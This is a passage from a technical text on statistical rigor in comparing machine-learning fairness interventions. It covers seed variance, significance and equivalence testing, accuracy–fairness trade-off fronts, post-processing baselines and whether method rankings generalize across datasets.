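Some papers train a method several times and report the best result. With normally distributed results, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of fifty 2.25. If the standard deviation is 3 points, a method reported by its best of five runs will seem about 3.5 points fairer than it typically is. If the paper reports the baseline's average, an intervention that has no effect will appear to work. Reporting the best run for both methods still favors the one with more runs. When the methods are identical, the best of ten beats the best of three by about 2 points on average.

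If researchers choose a run using validation data, its test score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's performance. But the score is the result of choosing among several runs, so the baseline needs the same number of attempts. Choosing may also improve performance very little, since the image classifiers that did well on one set of data in Jordan's experiments hardly did better than the others on another set.

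### What should change between runs

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) argues that runs that differ only in their seed are a poor basis for comparing methods. In this view, the seed is a setting of the training procedure, like the learning rate. To compare the best model each method can produce, researchers should search for a good seed as well, then compare the resulting models on resampled test data. Averages over random seeds would include many models that nobody would use. To compare the methods as whole families of models, researchers should vary all the settings, because models that differ only by seed are "a small biased slice of the family".

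Bethard examined 85 articles on language processing from 2015 to 2021 that mention random seeds. In 24 of them the researchers used a single fixed seed, and in another 24 they compared methods by varying only the seed. Bethard classifies both practices as risky.

The argument is convincing for claims about a method in general. A fairness intervention may outperform another at one learning rate and do worse at a second, and running more seeds at the first rate would not reveal this. The argument is less convincing for a developer who will adopt the published settings and retrain every month. That developer needs to know how much the results vary at those settings, and varying the seed is part of measuring that. The advice to search for the best seed suits a leaderboard, but a fairness benchmark should rarely follow it, because the next retraining will not reproduce the lucky run.

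Bouthillier and colleagues measured the variation that a seeds-only design misses. On five tasks involving images, text and proteins, they varied one source of randomness at a time, training a model 200 times for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Repeating the automatic hyperparameter search caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights.

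A source of variation still affects the results when it is fixed. All runs then share one arbitrary choice, which makes them correlated, so the formula for overlapping splits applies again. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, the average of 100 runs was at best about as precise as the average of two runs in which everything varied. Varying everything except the search for settings was much better, equivalent to between 2 and 100 fully varied runs depending on the task. This approach took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for repeating the search every time.

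They advise changing the split, the initial weights, the data order and any other random choice in every run, and repeating the tuning if the budget allows. The experiments measured overall performance, not fairness gaps. A gap depends on fewer people than accuracy does, so the choice of split probably matters at least as much for gaps as for accuracy. Extra models trained within one split to measure self-consistency do not count as separate splits.

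Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a criterion that is easier to interpret than a difference in averages: the probability that method A beats method B in one random pair of runs. In the example at the start, with a true difference of 4 points and independent runs, this probability would be 83%. They recommend a threshold of 75% and calculate that 29 runs are needed to detect such an advantage reliably. The 95% interval for the probability must lie entirely above 50%, with its upper end above 75%. The second condition is weak, because it is met whenever the data don't rule out a meaningful advantage.

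In simulations, this criterion found a false improvement about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements. Comparing single runs, with a required improvement typical of published gains, found a false improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real ones. Averaging 50 runs with the same required improvement missed about 90% of real ones, because the requirement was not adjusted for the greater precision of the averages.

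### Rank tests and many comparisons

Fairness scores often have outliers, which can distort a *t*-test. Rank tests are less sensitive to outliers because they use ranks instead of the raw values. For independent runs, the Mann–Whitney test ranks all the scores together and checks whether one method has most of the low ranks. For paired runs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences.

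With few runs, these tests cannot give a small *p*-value however large the effect is. Five pairs can have 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, and all the signs agree in only two of them, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. El Kacemi and colleagues mention this limit and report each seed's result instead. With three pairs, the minimum is 0.25. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six pairs, or at least four independent runs per method for the Mann–Whitney test.

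A benchmark with many methods and metrics needs stricter thresholds. In 20 independent tests of interventions that have no effect, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 is 64%. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. It compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. It uses the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and counts the *k* smallest as findings.

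Suppose five interventions have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.024, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, four are significant. Three remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and two after Holm's. Holm suits a short list of main claims. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), for example, applies it to the six *p*-values from comparing every pair of models on a task. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad screen whose findings others will check.

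Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the number of runs needed. If a benchmark compares 22 interventions with a baseline, Holm's first threshold is 0.0023, and a signed-rank test needs at least ten pairs to reach it. The easiest remedy is to name one primary metric in advance and correct only across interventions.

### Claiming that there is no difference

A nonsignificant result does not establish that two methods are equally fair. The three-run interval of −2.8 to 10.8 points includes zero, but it also includes very large improvements. To claim equivalence, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would ignore, and run two one-sided tests. One tests whether the difference is above the negative margin, and the other tests whether it is below the positive margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between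 the two margins.

Showing that two methods are equivalent takes many runs. If two methods have equal means and a standard deviation of 3 points, a test with an equivalence margin of 2 points needs about 39 runs of each method for 80% power. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* applies equivalence testing to two training methods with two seeds each. The paired test gave *p* = 0.28, so the data could not establish equivalence.

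A few runs can still rule out a large effect. El Kacemi and colleagues decided in advance that only a reduction of at least 0.05 in demographic parity difference would be meaningful. Over five seeds, the average difference for gender rose from 0.149 to 0.156. If the runs count as independent, the 95% interval for the change is roughly −0.006 to 0.019, which excludes a meaningful reduction. This result holds only for their 1,000 test cases, only 69 of which were in the smaller group.

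Authors often claim that an intervention improves fairness "without loss of accuracy". This claim needs only one of the two tests, the non-inferiority test, with a margin such as one percentage point. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) uses this test to check whether a model with 50 genetic measurements does almost as well as one with 1,000.

### When only one run is affordable

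Researchers who say they have enough compute for only one run often mean one run of each of many configurations. If they spread 20 runs over 20 configurations, they can't tell any two apart unless the difference is huge. They could instead use those 20 runs to compare one intervention with its baseline, with ten runs of each.

If a model is too large for anyone to train twice, the claim should be about that model, not the method. A bootstrap over the people in the test set, or a standard formula, then gives a valid interval for the model's gap. For demographic parity, Ferrara and colleagues recommend the standard formula only if there are at least 30 approved and 30 refused people in the group, and as many of each outside it. Otherwise they use a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that all rates are equally plausible and then updates on the data. If a model refuses all five members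 of a group, the standard formula gives an approval rate of zero with no uncertainty, while the Bayesian interval runs from 0.4% to 46%.

Researchers can also estimate training variance without repeated runs of the new method. If only the new method takes too much compute to retrain, they can train the baseline repeatedly and, as Sellam and colleagues advise, report where the single result falls in the baseline's distribution. With ten baseline runs, and assuming that both methods vary equally, the single result has to lie about 2.4 standard deviations from the baseline's average to be significant at the 5% level. For networks that train for many epochs, Ganesh and colleagues propose using the variation between late epochs of one run instead of retraining. If neither option is available, researchers can get a rough threshold by applying the 2.77 rule to a standard deviation from a smaller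 model or a similar published experiment.

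## Tuning, base models and the trade-off between accuracy and fairness

With enough runs, researchers can establish that one method's average gap is smaller than another's. The method with the smaller gap is not necessarily better, because reducing the gap may have lowered its accuracy. Suppose method A reaches 82% accuracy with a gap of 4 percentage points, and method B reaches 84% with a gap of 7. Each pair of numbers comes from one value of the control parameter. At a higher value, B might have reached 83% with a gap of 4, making it more accurate than A with the same gap. The results also depend on settings unrelated to fairness, such as the learning rate, and on the type of model the method is applied to.

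### When one model beats another

One model dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as fair, and strictly better on one of the two. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, write the condition for demographic parity. Model f dominates model f′ if

Acc(f) ≥ Acc(f′) and |DDP(f)| ≤ |DDP(f′)|,

and at least one of the inequalities is strict. Acc is the accuracy and DDP the difference between the groups' selection rates. The Pareto front consists of the results that no other available model dominates. Here are four invented models.

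| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| P | 85% | 12 points |
| Q | 84% | 6 points |
| R | 82% | 8 points |
| S | 80% | 2 points |

Q dominates R, so nobody who cares only about accuracy and the gap should choose R. P, Q and S are on the front. Choosing Q over P lowers accuracy by one point and narrows the gap by six, while choosing S over Q lowers accuracy by four points and narrows the gap by four. For a developer who would give up at most *w* points of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point, the best choice is P if *w* is below 1/6, Q if it is between 1/6 and 1, and S if it is above 1. A benchmark can eliminate R, but setting *w* requires a judgment about how much harm errors and disparities do.

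### One setting for every method

To make the comparison equal, Han and colleagues trained every method on a given FFB dataset with the same network, learning rate and batch size (the number of examples the network processes before each update). They varied only the control parameter, typically over 10 to 15 values. To show many datasets in one graph, they divided each method's accuracy and disparity by the baseline's.

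They concluded from their 45,079 experiments that HSIC had the best trade-off overall, although it did less well on images. HSIC penalizes statistical dependence between a model's predictions and the sensitive attribute, which it measures with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. Adversarial debiasing was the least controllable method, since raising its control parameter did not reliably make the model fairer.

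A drawback of dividing by the baseline is that halving the gap looks equally impressive on every dataset. On ACSEmployment, the selection rates of men and women differ by only 0.6 points, so halving the gap changes it by 0.3 points, not much more than the baseline's standard deviation of 0.2.

In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh and colleagues reran FFB's code to see whether its ranking depended on the fixed settings. They used seven tabular datasets, the same seven methods with three control values each, and seven training settings per dataset. On Adult, the batch size ranged from 128 to 4,096, the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1, and the network from one hidden layer to four.

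HSIC had the best trade-off on Adult at FFB's setting. At other settings, the prejudice remover and DiffDP, which directly penalizes the gap in selection rate, did as well or better. With the largest batches and the highest learning rate, most of the methods that did well elsewhere failed to converge, while adversarial debiasing and LAFTR, which had not stood out at other settings, gave good fairness scores. Someone who has to train quickly, with few updates, might therefore choose a method that ranks low in FFB.

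Ganesh and colleagues also examined why the ranking changed between datasets. HSIC was not the clear winner on COMPAS or German Credit, where FFB uses batches of only 32 people. The method estimates dependence by comparing pairs of people within a batch. A batch of 32 contains 496 pairs, while a batch of 1,024 contains more than half a million, so the estimate is much noisier in small batches. Most of FFB's datasets are large, so pooling the results hid this weakness. Batch size is a plausible explanation, but COMPAS and German Credit differ from the other datasets in many other ways. Varying only the batch size on one dataset would be a better test. The experiments include such settings, but Ganesh and colleagues left looking for consistent trends across settings to future work.

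Their explanation of LAFTR's results is weaker. LAFTR trains a network to re-encode each record so that a second network cannot recover the sensitive attribute. It did poorly on most datasets but well on COMPAS. FFB uses one-hot encoding, which turns a category with seven possible values into seven columns. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the extra columns make good re-encoding harder, and they describe COMPAS as having the smallest input. But the dataset table by Han and colleagues lists 405 columns for COMPAS after preprocessing, compared with 101 for Adult and 58 for German Credit. Unless that table is wrong, the number of columns cannot explain the result. Rerunning LAFTR with a more compact encoding would show whether one-hot encoding is the cause.

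Finally, they kept only the models on each method's Pareto front, across all settings and seeds. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset. On Adult, the best were DiffDP, the prejudice remover and HSIC. On German Credit, all seven were competitive, but that dataset is too small to distinguish the methods reliably.

### What each kind of comparison rewards

Fixed settings take less computation than tuning each method, and they make it easy to see that no method received special treatment. FFB took 14,428 GPU hours, and repeating everything at seven settings would take about 100,000. However, the chosen setting may suit some methods better than others. Defrance and colleagues chose the network and training settings that worked best for the baseline, then used them for every intervention. This is realistic for a developer who adds an intervention to an existing system, but it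 puts any intervention that needs different training at a disadvantage.

Giving every method the same tuning budget is closer to how a careful developer works, and it keeps a method from winning just because it had more attempts. The budget can be set in runs or in computing time. On ACSIncome, Ganesh and colleagues measured about 7 minutes per run for DiffDP and 10 for HSIC, so the time needed for 50 runs of HSIC would allow 68 of DiffDP. Benchmark designers should state which measure they equalize and publish both.

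A front built from the best runs also favors lucky seeds. FFB splits its data only into training and test sets, and Ganesh and colleagues used its setup, so they seem to have selected the models on their fronts by test score. Suppose a researcher trains a method with 20 seeds, and every model has a true accuracy of 80% and a true gap of 6 points. The measured accuracy and gap have independent random errors, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 points. On average, about 3.6 of the runs (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) will be on the front. The most accurate will score about 80.9%, and the fairest will have a measured gap of about 2.3 points. On a graph, the runs on the front will look like a trade-off curve, even though all 20 models have the same true accuracy and gap.

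Researchers can keep the benefits of tuning without rewarding luck:

1. Publish the range of each setting, and draw the same number of random combinations for every method, including the baseline.
2. Train one model per combination and score it on validation data.
3. Choose a combination by a rule fixed in advance, such as the highest accuracy with a gap of at most 5 points.
4. Retrain the chosen combination with fresh seeds and report all of these runs on the test data.

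In the example, the researcher might choose the run with a measured gap of 2.3 points, but ten fresh runs would average about 6 points. With 50 combinations per method, the retest adds only ten runs. Using new splits would make the retest stronger, but the researcher would have to repeat the tuning within each split. Otherwise, the test set could include people whose data influenced the choice of settings.

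### The base model and unprocessing

Equal tuning does not help if the methods use different kinds of base model. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that this has distorted many comparisons with post-processing. For example, one method might apply group thresholds to a logistic regression, while another builds its intervention into gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and usually predicts better on tabular data. The second method may then perform better only because of its base model.

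They also object that researchers usually set group thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, while most other methods leave a small gap. Those methods then look more accurate partly because they meet a weaker requirement.

Their remedy, "unprocessing", recovers the unconstrained model behind a fair one. An invented example shows the steps:

1. Ordinary model A has an accuracy of 80% and an equalized odds difference of 15 points. Group thresholds reduce the difference to 3 points, and accuracy falls to 77%.
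2. A rival method produces model B, with an accuracy of 78% and a difference of 3 points. It appears to beat post-processing.
3. The researcher keeps B's scores but replaces its thresholds with the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This unprocessed version of B has an accuracy of 82% and a difference of 16 points, so B's scores were better than A's from the start.
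4. The researcher now sets group thresholds on B's scores that bring the difference back to 3 points. Accuracy is 79%, one point higher than the rival method achieved with the same scores.

Steps 3 and 4 solve the same problem with different limits. The researcher minimizes the expected cost of errors while keeping the differences between groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate to at most *r*. Setting *r* to zero requires exact equality, and removing the limit gives unprocessing. The model must be able to reach each group's pair of rates with a threshold or a random mixture of thresholds. Exact equality therefore restricts every group to rates that the model can also reach for the group it predicts worst. Cruz and Hardt write the problem as a linear program, which ordinary software usually solves in seconds.

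"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" tested 20 combinations of model type and intervention, including four without an intervention, on the five Folktables tasks and a medical survey. With 50 random settings per combination, this gave 1,000 models per scenario and 11,000 across 11 scenarios. For each scenario, the study unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data, picked the most accurate, and applied group thresholds to it at fairness-violation limits spaced 0.01 apart. It then compared the results with all the original models on test data. In every scenario, the single post-processed model matched or dominated all the others, within 95% bootstrap intervals.

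The other interventions can still be useful. In the main experiment, with four racial groups, the most accurate model on three of the five Folktables tasks came from a method that included a fairness intervention. Cruz and Hardt say one possible reason such methods sometimes predict better is that they use more computation. One of them, exponentiated gradient, took about ten times as long to train as its base model. Some of these results may also be due to chance, because each top model was chosen from so many.

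A match within the intervals also does not show that the methods are equally good, especially on the medical survey, where the intervals were wide. In theory, group thresholds are close to optimal if the scores are nearly as accurate as the recorded features allow. Gradient boosting on large tables plausibly meets this condition, but Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they studied only equalized odds. Other researchers have constructed cases in which thresholds are far from optimal.

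Sakata and Fukuchi report a method that does better than ordinary post-processing, with fairness measured by demographic parity instead of error rates. It trains a network to place people close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier, then sets group thresholds as usual. The fairest classifier gives up some accuracy to equalize selection rates. If a developer loosens the fairness limit, the thresholds move back toward the most accurate ones, and decisions about people near the fairest boundary change first. A small loosening therefore recovers more accuracy when more people are near that boundary. This need not contradict Cruz and Hardt, since the fairness step is still post-processing and only the scores have changed. The two would conflict if a model with lower unconstrained accuracy overtook a more accurate one once both had to be fair. In the model pairs that Cruz and Hardt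 examined, the more accurate model stayed ahead at every level of fairness. A benchmark can check for such a reversal by unprocessing both models and comparing their full threshold curves.

For now, any benchmark on tabular data should include group-specific thresholds, applied to the best available scores, as a standard comparison. If the law or the data rule out such thresholds, the benchmark's designers should state this and compare the remaining methods with one another.

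### Fairness by making the model worse

Group thresholds are a demanding standard. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a minimum one: an intervention should do better than damaging the model at random. Fairea takes the ordinary model's predictions and replaces a random 10% of them with the more common label. It repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, when everyone gets the same answer and the gap between groups is zero. The resulting points form a line on the graph of accuracy against fairness.

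In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants, the bank's model is 84.8% accurate and has a gap in selection rate of 17 points. Most applicants would default, so the replacement is a refusal, and refusing everyone is 54% accurate. If the program replaces a share *m* of the decisions, the expected results are

accuracy = 84.8 − 30.8*m* and gap = 17(1 − *m*).

Replacing half of the decisions halves the gap to 8.5 points and lowers accuracy to 69.4%. An intervention that reaches the same gap with 75% accuracy would therefore count as a good trade-off under Fairea, despite losing almost ten points of accuracy. But lowering only group B's threshold, as in the earlier comparison of targets, closes the gap completely and leaves accuracy at 83.8%. An intervention that beats Fairea's line does better than replacing randomly chosen decisions, but developers should expect much more than that.

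Even so, the 12 methods Hort and colleagues studied failed this test in 49% of cases. In 15%, the method reduced bias but did worse than the line, and in 34% it made the model both less accurate and more biased. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied 17 methods to eight tasks, with 50 repetitions each, and found that accuracy and fairness both got worse in 25% of cases. Some of these losses may be noise. If accuracy and bias varied independently, a method with no effect would do worse on both in about a quarter of cases. Benchmarks should therefore also report how many of the losses exceed the normal variation between runs.

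The test is harder to pass on some datasets than on others. On Adult, an ordinary model is about 85% accurate and always predicting a low income is about 75% accurate. The line gives up those 10 points of accuracy to close a gap of about 17 points, or 0.6 points of accuracy per point of fairness. In the loan example, it gives up 1.8 points per point of fairness, so an intervention can lose three times as much accuracy for the same gain in fairness and still pass. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) reports that its method, FairHOME, beat the line in 87.7% of cases. That percentage cannot be compared with one from a different set of tasks, and it does not show how FairHOME compares with group thresholds.

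Fairea also needs a performance measure that covers both classes. Randomly changing approvals to refusals would raise the share of defaulters whom the bank refuses, so on that measure it would look like an improvement. For this reason, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used only five of their 11 performance measures with Fairea.

### Turning a curve into a number

A full trade-off curve is hard to put in a table, so benchmarks summarize it. The easiest summary to interpret is the best accuracy a method reaches within a fairness limit. Defrance and colleagues report this for ACSPublicCoverage. In one test, no group defined by sex, age or race could have a selection rate more than 10% above or below the overall rate. Only two of ten methods met this limit. The post-processing method by Cruz and Hardt was 77.5% accurate, compared with 78.8% for the baseline, and exponentiated gradient was 49.6% accurate.

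The result changes if users need scores instead of decisions. Defrance and colleagues measured score quality as the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive label scores higher than a randomly chosen person with a negative one. The baseline reached 81.2%, but the same post-processing method reached about 69%, because it is designed to produce decisions.

Comparing methods at a limit also requires models that come close to it. To fill their tables, Defrance and colleagues added between two and six control values per method by hand, so the search was not equally thorough for every method. Adding values by a fixed rule would treat the methods more equally. For example, the rule could repeatedly halve the interval in which a method crosses the limit.

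Area measures use the whole curve. Fairea draws a vertical and a horizontal line from a method's result to the baseline line and reports the area they enclose. In two dimensions, the hypervolume is the area of all results that are better than a chosen reference point and dominated by at least one model on the front. Cruz and Hardt used a similar area to compare the other interventions and found that exponentiated gradient and FairGBM, a version of gradient boosting with fairness constraints, performed best.

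The choice of reference point can determine which method ranks first. Suppose one method produces models P, Q and S from the first table, and another produces only model T, with an accuracy of 83% and a gap of 3 points.

| Reference point | Hypervolume of P, Q and S | Hypervolume of T |
|---|---|---|
| 75% accuracy, 15-point gap | 104 | 96 |
| 78% accuracy, 10-point gap | 32 | 35 |

The first method wins with the looser reference point partly because of P, whose 12-point gap might be unacceptable in practice. The stricter reference point excludes P, and T wins. It is better to report accuracy at two or three fairness limits fixed in advance, and to use the hypervolume only as a secondary measure with a published reference point.

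### Uncertainty in two dimensions

Each point on a trade-off curve is uncertain in both directions, and the two errors may be related. If the more accurate runs also tend to have larger gaps, separate error bars for accuracy and fairness will hide this. In their ABCFair benchmark, Defrance and colleagues therefore draw a confidence ellipse around the average of five runs with different seeds and splits. If z̄ is the average pair of scores, C the covariance matrix of the runs and R their number, the ellipse contains every pair z for which

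(z − z̄)ᵀ (C/R)⁻¹ (z − z̄) ≤ c.

The ellipse tilts when accuracy and fairness vary together, and the constant c fixes its size.

Defrance and colleagues draw their ellipses at one standard deviation (c = 1). In two dimensions, such an ellipse contains the true average about 39% of the time when there are many runs, and 28% of the time when there are only five normally distributed runs. For a single score with many runs, a range of one standard error contains the true average about 68% of the time. A 95% ellipse for five runs needs c = 25.5, which makes it about five times as wide in every direction. Two one-standard-deviation ellipses that do not touch are therefore weak evidence of a difference.

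Researchers can test for dominance by subtracting method B's scores from method A's on each split and drawing a 95% ellipse for the average difference. A dominates B convincingly only if every point in the ellipse represents higher accuracy and a smaller gap for A. If every point represents a smaller gap but some represent lower accuracy, the data support the claim that A is fairer but don't settle whether it is less accurate than B.

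## Whether a ranking of methods holds on other datasets

Suppose method A convincingly dominates method B on ACSIncome. A developer with hospital records still has to guess which will do better on them. A ranking generalizes if the same order tends to hold on datasets that the researchers did not test. This could mean that A is better on average across many datasets, or that A will probably beat B on the next one. A can be better on average even if it is only slightly more likely than not to beat B on the next dataset.

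### More runs or more datasets

Let D be the difference between the scores of A and B in run *r* on dataset *d*. A simple model splits it into three parts:

D_dr = δ + u_d + e_dr.

Here δ is A's average advantage over all datasets of the relevant kind. The term u_d is the amount by which its advantage on dataset *d* departs from that average, with standard deviation τ, and e_dr is the chance variation of a single run, with standard deviation σ. With M datasets and R runs on each, the estimated average advantage has a variance of

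τ²/M + σ²/(MR).

Extra seeds shrink only the second part. Say that τ is 4 points and σ is 3.

| Datasets | Runs per dataset | Total runs | Standard error of the average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 2.0 points |
| 16 | 5 | 80 | 1.1 points |

Twenty times as many runs barely reduce the error, while four times as many datasets halve it. Even if researchers knew that δ was exactly 2 points, A would be the better method on only 69% of datasets, assuming that u_d is normally distributed. If τ were 1 point, A would be better on 98%. A benchmark should therefore estimate τ as well as the average. Researchers can do this by taking the variance of the dataset averages and subtracting σ²/R, the part that comes from chance between runs. They need at least two runs per dataset to separate the two kinds of variation.

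### What the large comparisons found

In 2019, Friedler and colleagues found that the scores of four interventions on five datasets were sensitive to the random split. Later comparisons cover more methods and data. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Software Fairness*, an early version of the 17-method study that used Fairea's line, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported that the best method beat the others in only 29% of cases. Each case combined a task, a type of model and a set of metrics. If all 17 methods were interchangeable, each would win about 6% of the time, so 29% suggests a real but limited general advantage. The 17 methods are 12 algorithms, three of which were tested in two or three versions that may have split wins between them.

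Simson and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on the 136 scenarios of their FairGround corpus. In each scenario they trained seven interventions and a baseline logistic regression with five seeds, each with its own data split, for a total of 5,440 models. Many interventions changed a score by no more than 0.01 relative to the baseline. Learned fair representations, adversarial debiasing and grid search reduction (which tries many weightings of a fairness constraint) tended to rank well, but no method was consistently best. Learned fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model. The paper's text describes the post-processing method as group-specific thresholds, but a results table lists calibrated equalized odds, a different method, so the experiment is weak evidence against the group thresholds that Cruz and Hardt recommend.

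The choice of datasets also affected which methods looked worthwhile. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven interventions never came first on either fairness metric. In a collection of 16 openly licensed datasets, all seven came first at least once. Some of this difference is expected, because a larger collection gives every method more chances to come first by luck.

Results on images are similar. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods against ordinary training on seven datasets and tuned every method separately on each dataset. Most did not reliably beat a well-tuned baseline, and five different methods each had the smallest performance gap between groups on at least one dataset. RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and was not designed for fairness, improved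 overall performance on all seven datasets and raised or matched the performance of the worst-off group on each. Tan and colleagues also credit it with consistent gains in parity, but the gap between groups narrowed on only two datasets.

*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 methods on images with misleading cues. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time, so a network can learn to recognize water instead of waterbirds. A different method had the highest worst-group accuracy on each of three datasets. On a fourth, where the cues are unknown, only the seven methods that don't need cue labels could run.

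*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional debiasing methods for tabular data with eight that use a language model to make predictions and control the examples in its prompt. The conventional methods had equal opportunity differences about 60% smaller on average, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. The researchers got the same result with four stronger models, including GPT-5, but tested those only on the Adult dataset. Newer models have since overtaken all five. Earlier studies had favored language models partly because they used test sets with equal numbers from each group and label. When Li and colleagues switched from such a test set to one with natural proportions, the language models' demographic parity difference rose by 138%.

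In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained models on synthetic records made with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's data can noticeably affect the released data. Two post-processing methods gave the most dependable trade-offs: reject option classification, which changes decisions close to the threshold, and a method that adjusts decisions to equalize error rates.

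Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, asked whether ordinary engineering practices, such as oversampling, help more in some fields than in others. They found significant improvements in finance and none in economics. But they used only one dataset for each field, German Credit for finance and Adult for economics, and trained one model per combination, so the difference could come from the field, the dataset or chance.

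| Study | Methods | Data | Runs per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedler and colleagues | 4 | 5 datasets | 10 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | 17 | 8 tasks from 5 datasets | 50 |
| Simson and colleagues | 7 | 136 scenarios from 44 datasets (22 sources) | 5 |
| Tan and colleagues | 13 | 7 image datasets | 5 |
| Sarridis and colleagues | 12 | 3 image datasets, and a fourth for 7 methods | 5 |
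| Li and colleagues | 16 | 6 tasks from 3 datasets | 3 |
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | 8 | 4 datasets, one of them artificial | 20 |
| Parziale and colleagues | 8 | 5 datasets | 1 |

### Averaging scores and averaging ranks

When each method's score is averaged over all datasets, the datasets with large gaps dominate. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the conventional baseline had an equal opportunity difference by sex of 22.1 points on COMPAS and 1.1 points on a credit card dataset. Halving the COMPAS gap would lower the average of the two by 5.5 points, while removing the credit card gap completely would lower it by only about half a point. Dividing every gap by the baseline's, as in FFB, instead inflates tiny gaps.

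To put all datasets on the same scale, researchers rank the methods within each dataset, then average each method's ranks. The table does this for three of the 12 methods in *VB-Mitigator*, with worst-group accuracy in percent and the rank among all 12 in parentheses. BAdd feeds the misleading cue to the network during training so that the network does not have to learn it, DI trains a separate output layer for each value of the cue, and MAVias uses other models to find possible cues.

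| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Average accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAdd | 88.98 (1) | 94.00 (6) | 84.64 (2) | 89.2 | 3.0 |
| DI | 84.88 (3.5) | 91.64 (8) | 86.13 (1) | 87.6 | 4.2 |
| MAVias | 84.88 (3.5) | 95.90 (1) | 80.80 (3) | 87.2 | 2.5 |

BAdd has the best average accuracy, and MAVias has the best average rank. Ranks don't show how large the differences between methods are. BAdd came sixth on Waterbirds but was less than a point behind second place. Ranks also depend on which other methods are in the benchmark. Four methods came between MAVias and BAdd on Waterbirds. Without those four, BAdd's average rank would improve to 1.7 and MAVias's would stay at 2.5, putting BAdd ahead of MAVias even though neither method's scores had changed.

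The Friedman test checks whether average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If the methods were equally good, every order would be equally likely on each dataset, and all the average ranks would tend toward the middle. For N datasets, k methods and average ranks R̄ᵢ, the test statistic is

χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] × [Σᵢ R̄ᵢ² − k(k + 1)²/4],

which researchers compare with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the 12 methods on these three datasets it is 20.2, and *p* is about 0.04. The approximation is rough with so few datasets, but it suggests that the methods are not all equally good.

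The Nemenyi test then asks which pairs differ. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

CD = q √[k(k + 1) / (6N)],

where q allows for the number of pairs and is 3.27 for 12 methods at the 5% level. With three datasets, the critical difference is 9.6 ranks. The largest difference in the experiment is 9.2, between MAVias and a method whose training was unstable. So the Friedman test finds a difference somewhere, but three datasets are too few to show that even the best and worst methods differ.

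Tan and colleagues applied both tests to 12 of their methods and the baseline. With 13 entries and seven datasets, the critical difference is 6.9 ranks, and the largest possible difference is 12. Their results therefore do not show that most methods beat ordinary training, but they also do not show that the methods are equally good. Comparing each method only with the baseline would need fewer tests. RandAugment improved on the baseline on all seven datasets, which gives a *p*-value of 0.016 in a sign test, but this would not remain significant after Holm's correction for 13 methods.

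### Scenarios that share the same people

These tests assume that every dataset is a separate piece of evidence, but scenarios often are not independent. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the conventional baseline has the same accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score on Adult whether the protected attribute is sex or race, evidently because both tasks evaluate the same models on the same people.

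Ten versions of Folktables with an average correlation of 0.5 would carry about as much information as 1.8 independent datasets, by the formula for overlapping splits. The critical difference for the eight entries in the FairGround experiment is 0.9 ranks if all 136 scenarios are independent, 1.6 if only the 44 datasets are, and 2.2 if only the 22 sources are.

Counting every run as a separate piece of evidence exaggerates the precision much more. Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared models with and without an intervention in 20,998 matched pairs. The interventions reduced the equal opportunity difference by 0.119 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.116 to 0.121 and a *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁶. But the pairs came from combining classifiers, privacy levels, seeds and interventions on just four datasets, and the narrow interval applies only to those datasets. For conclusions about other datasets,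 the sample size is four, and a one-sided signed-rank test on four averages cannot give a *p*-value below 0.0625 even if the interventions helped on every dataset.

A multilevel model handles this by giving each level its own variation:

D = δ + (source effect) + (scenario effect) + (run effect).

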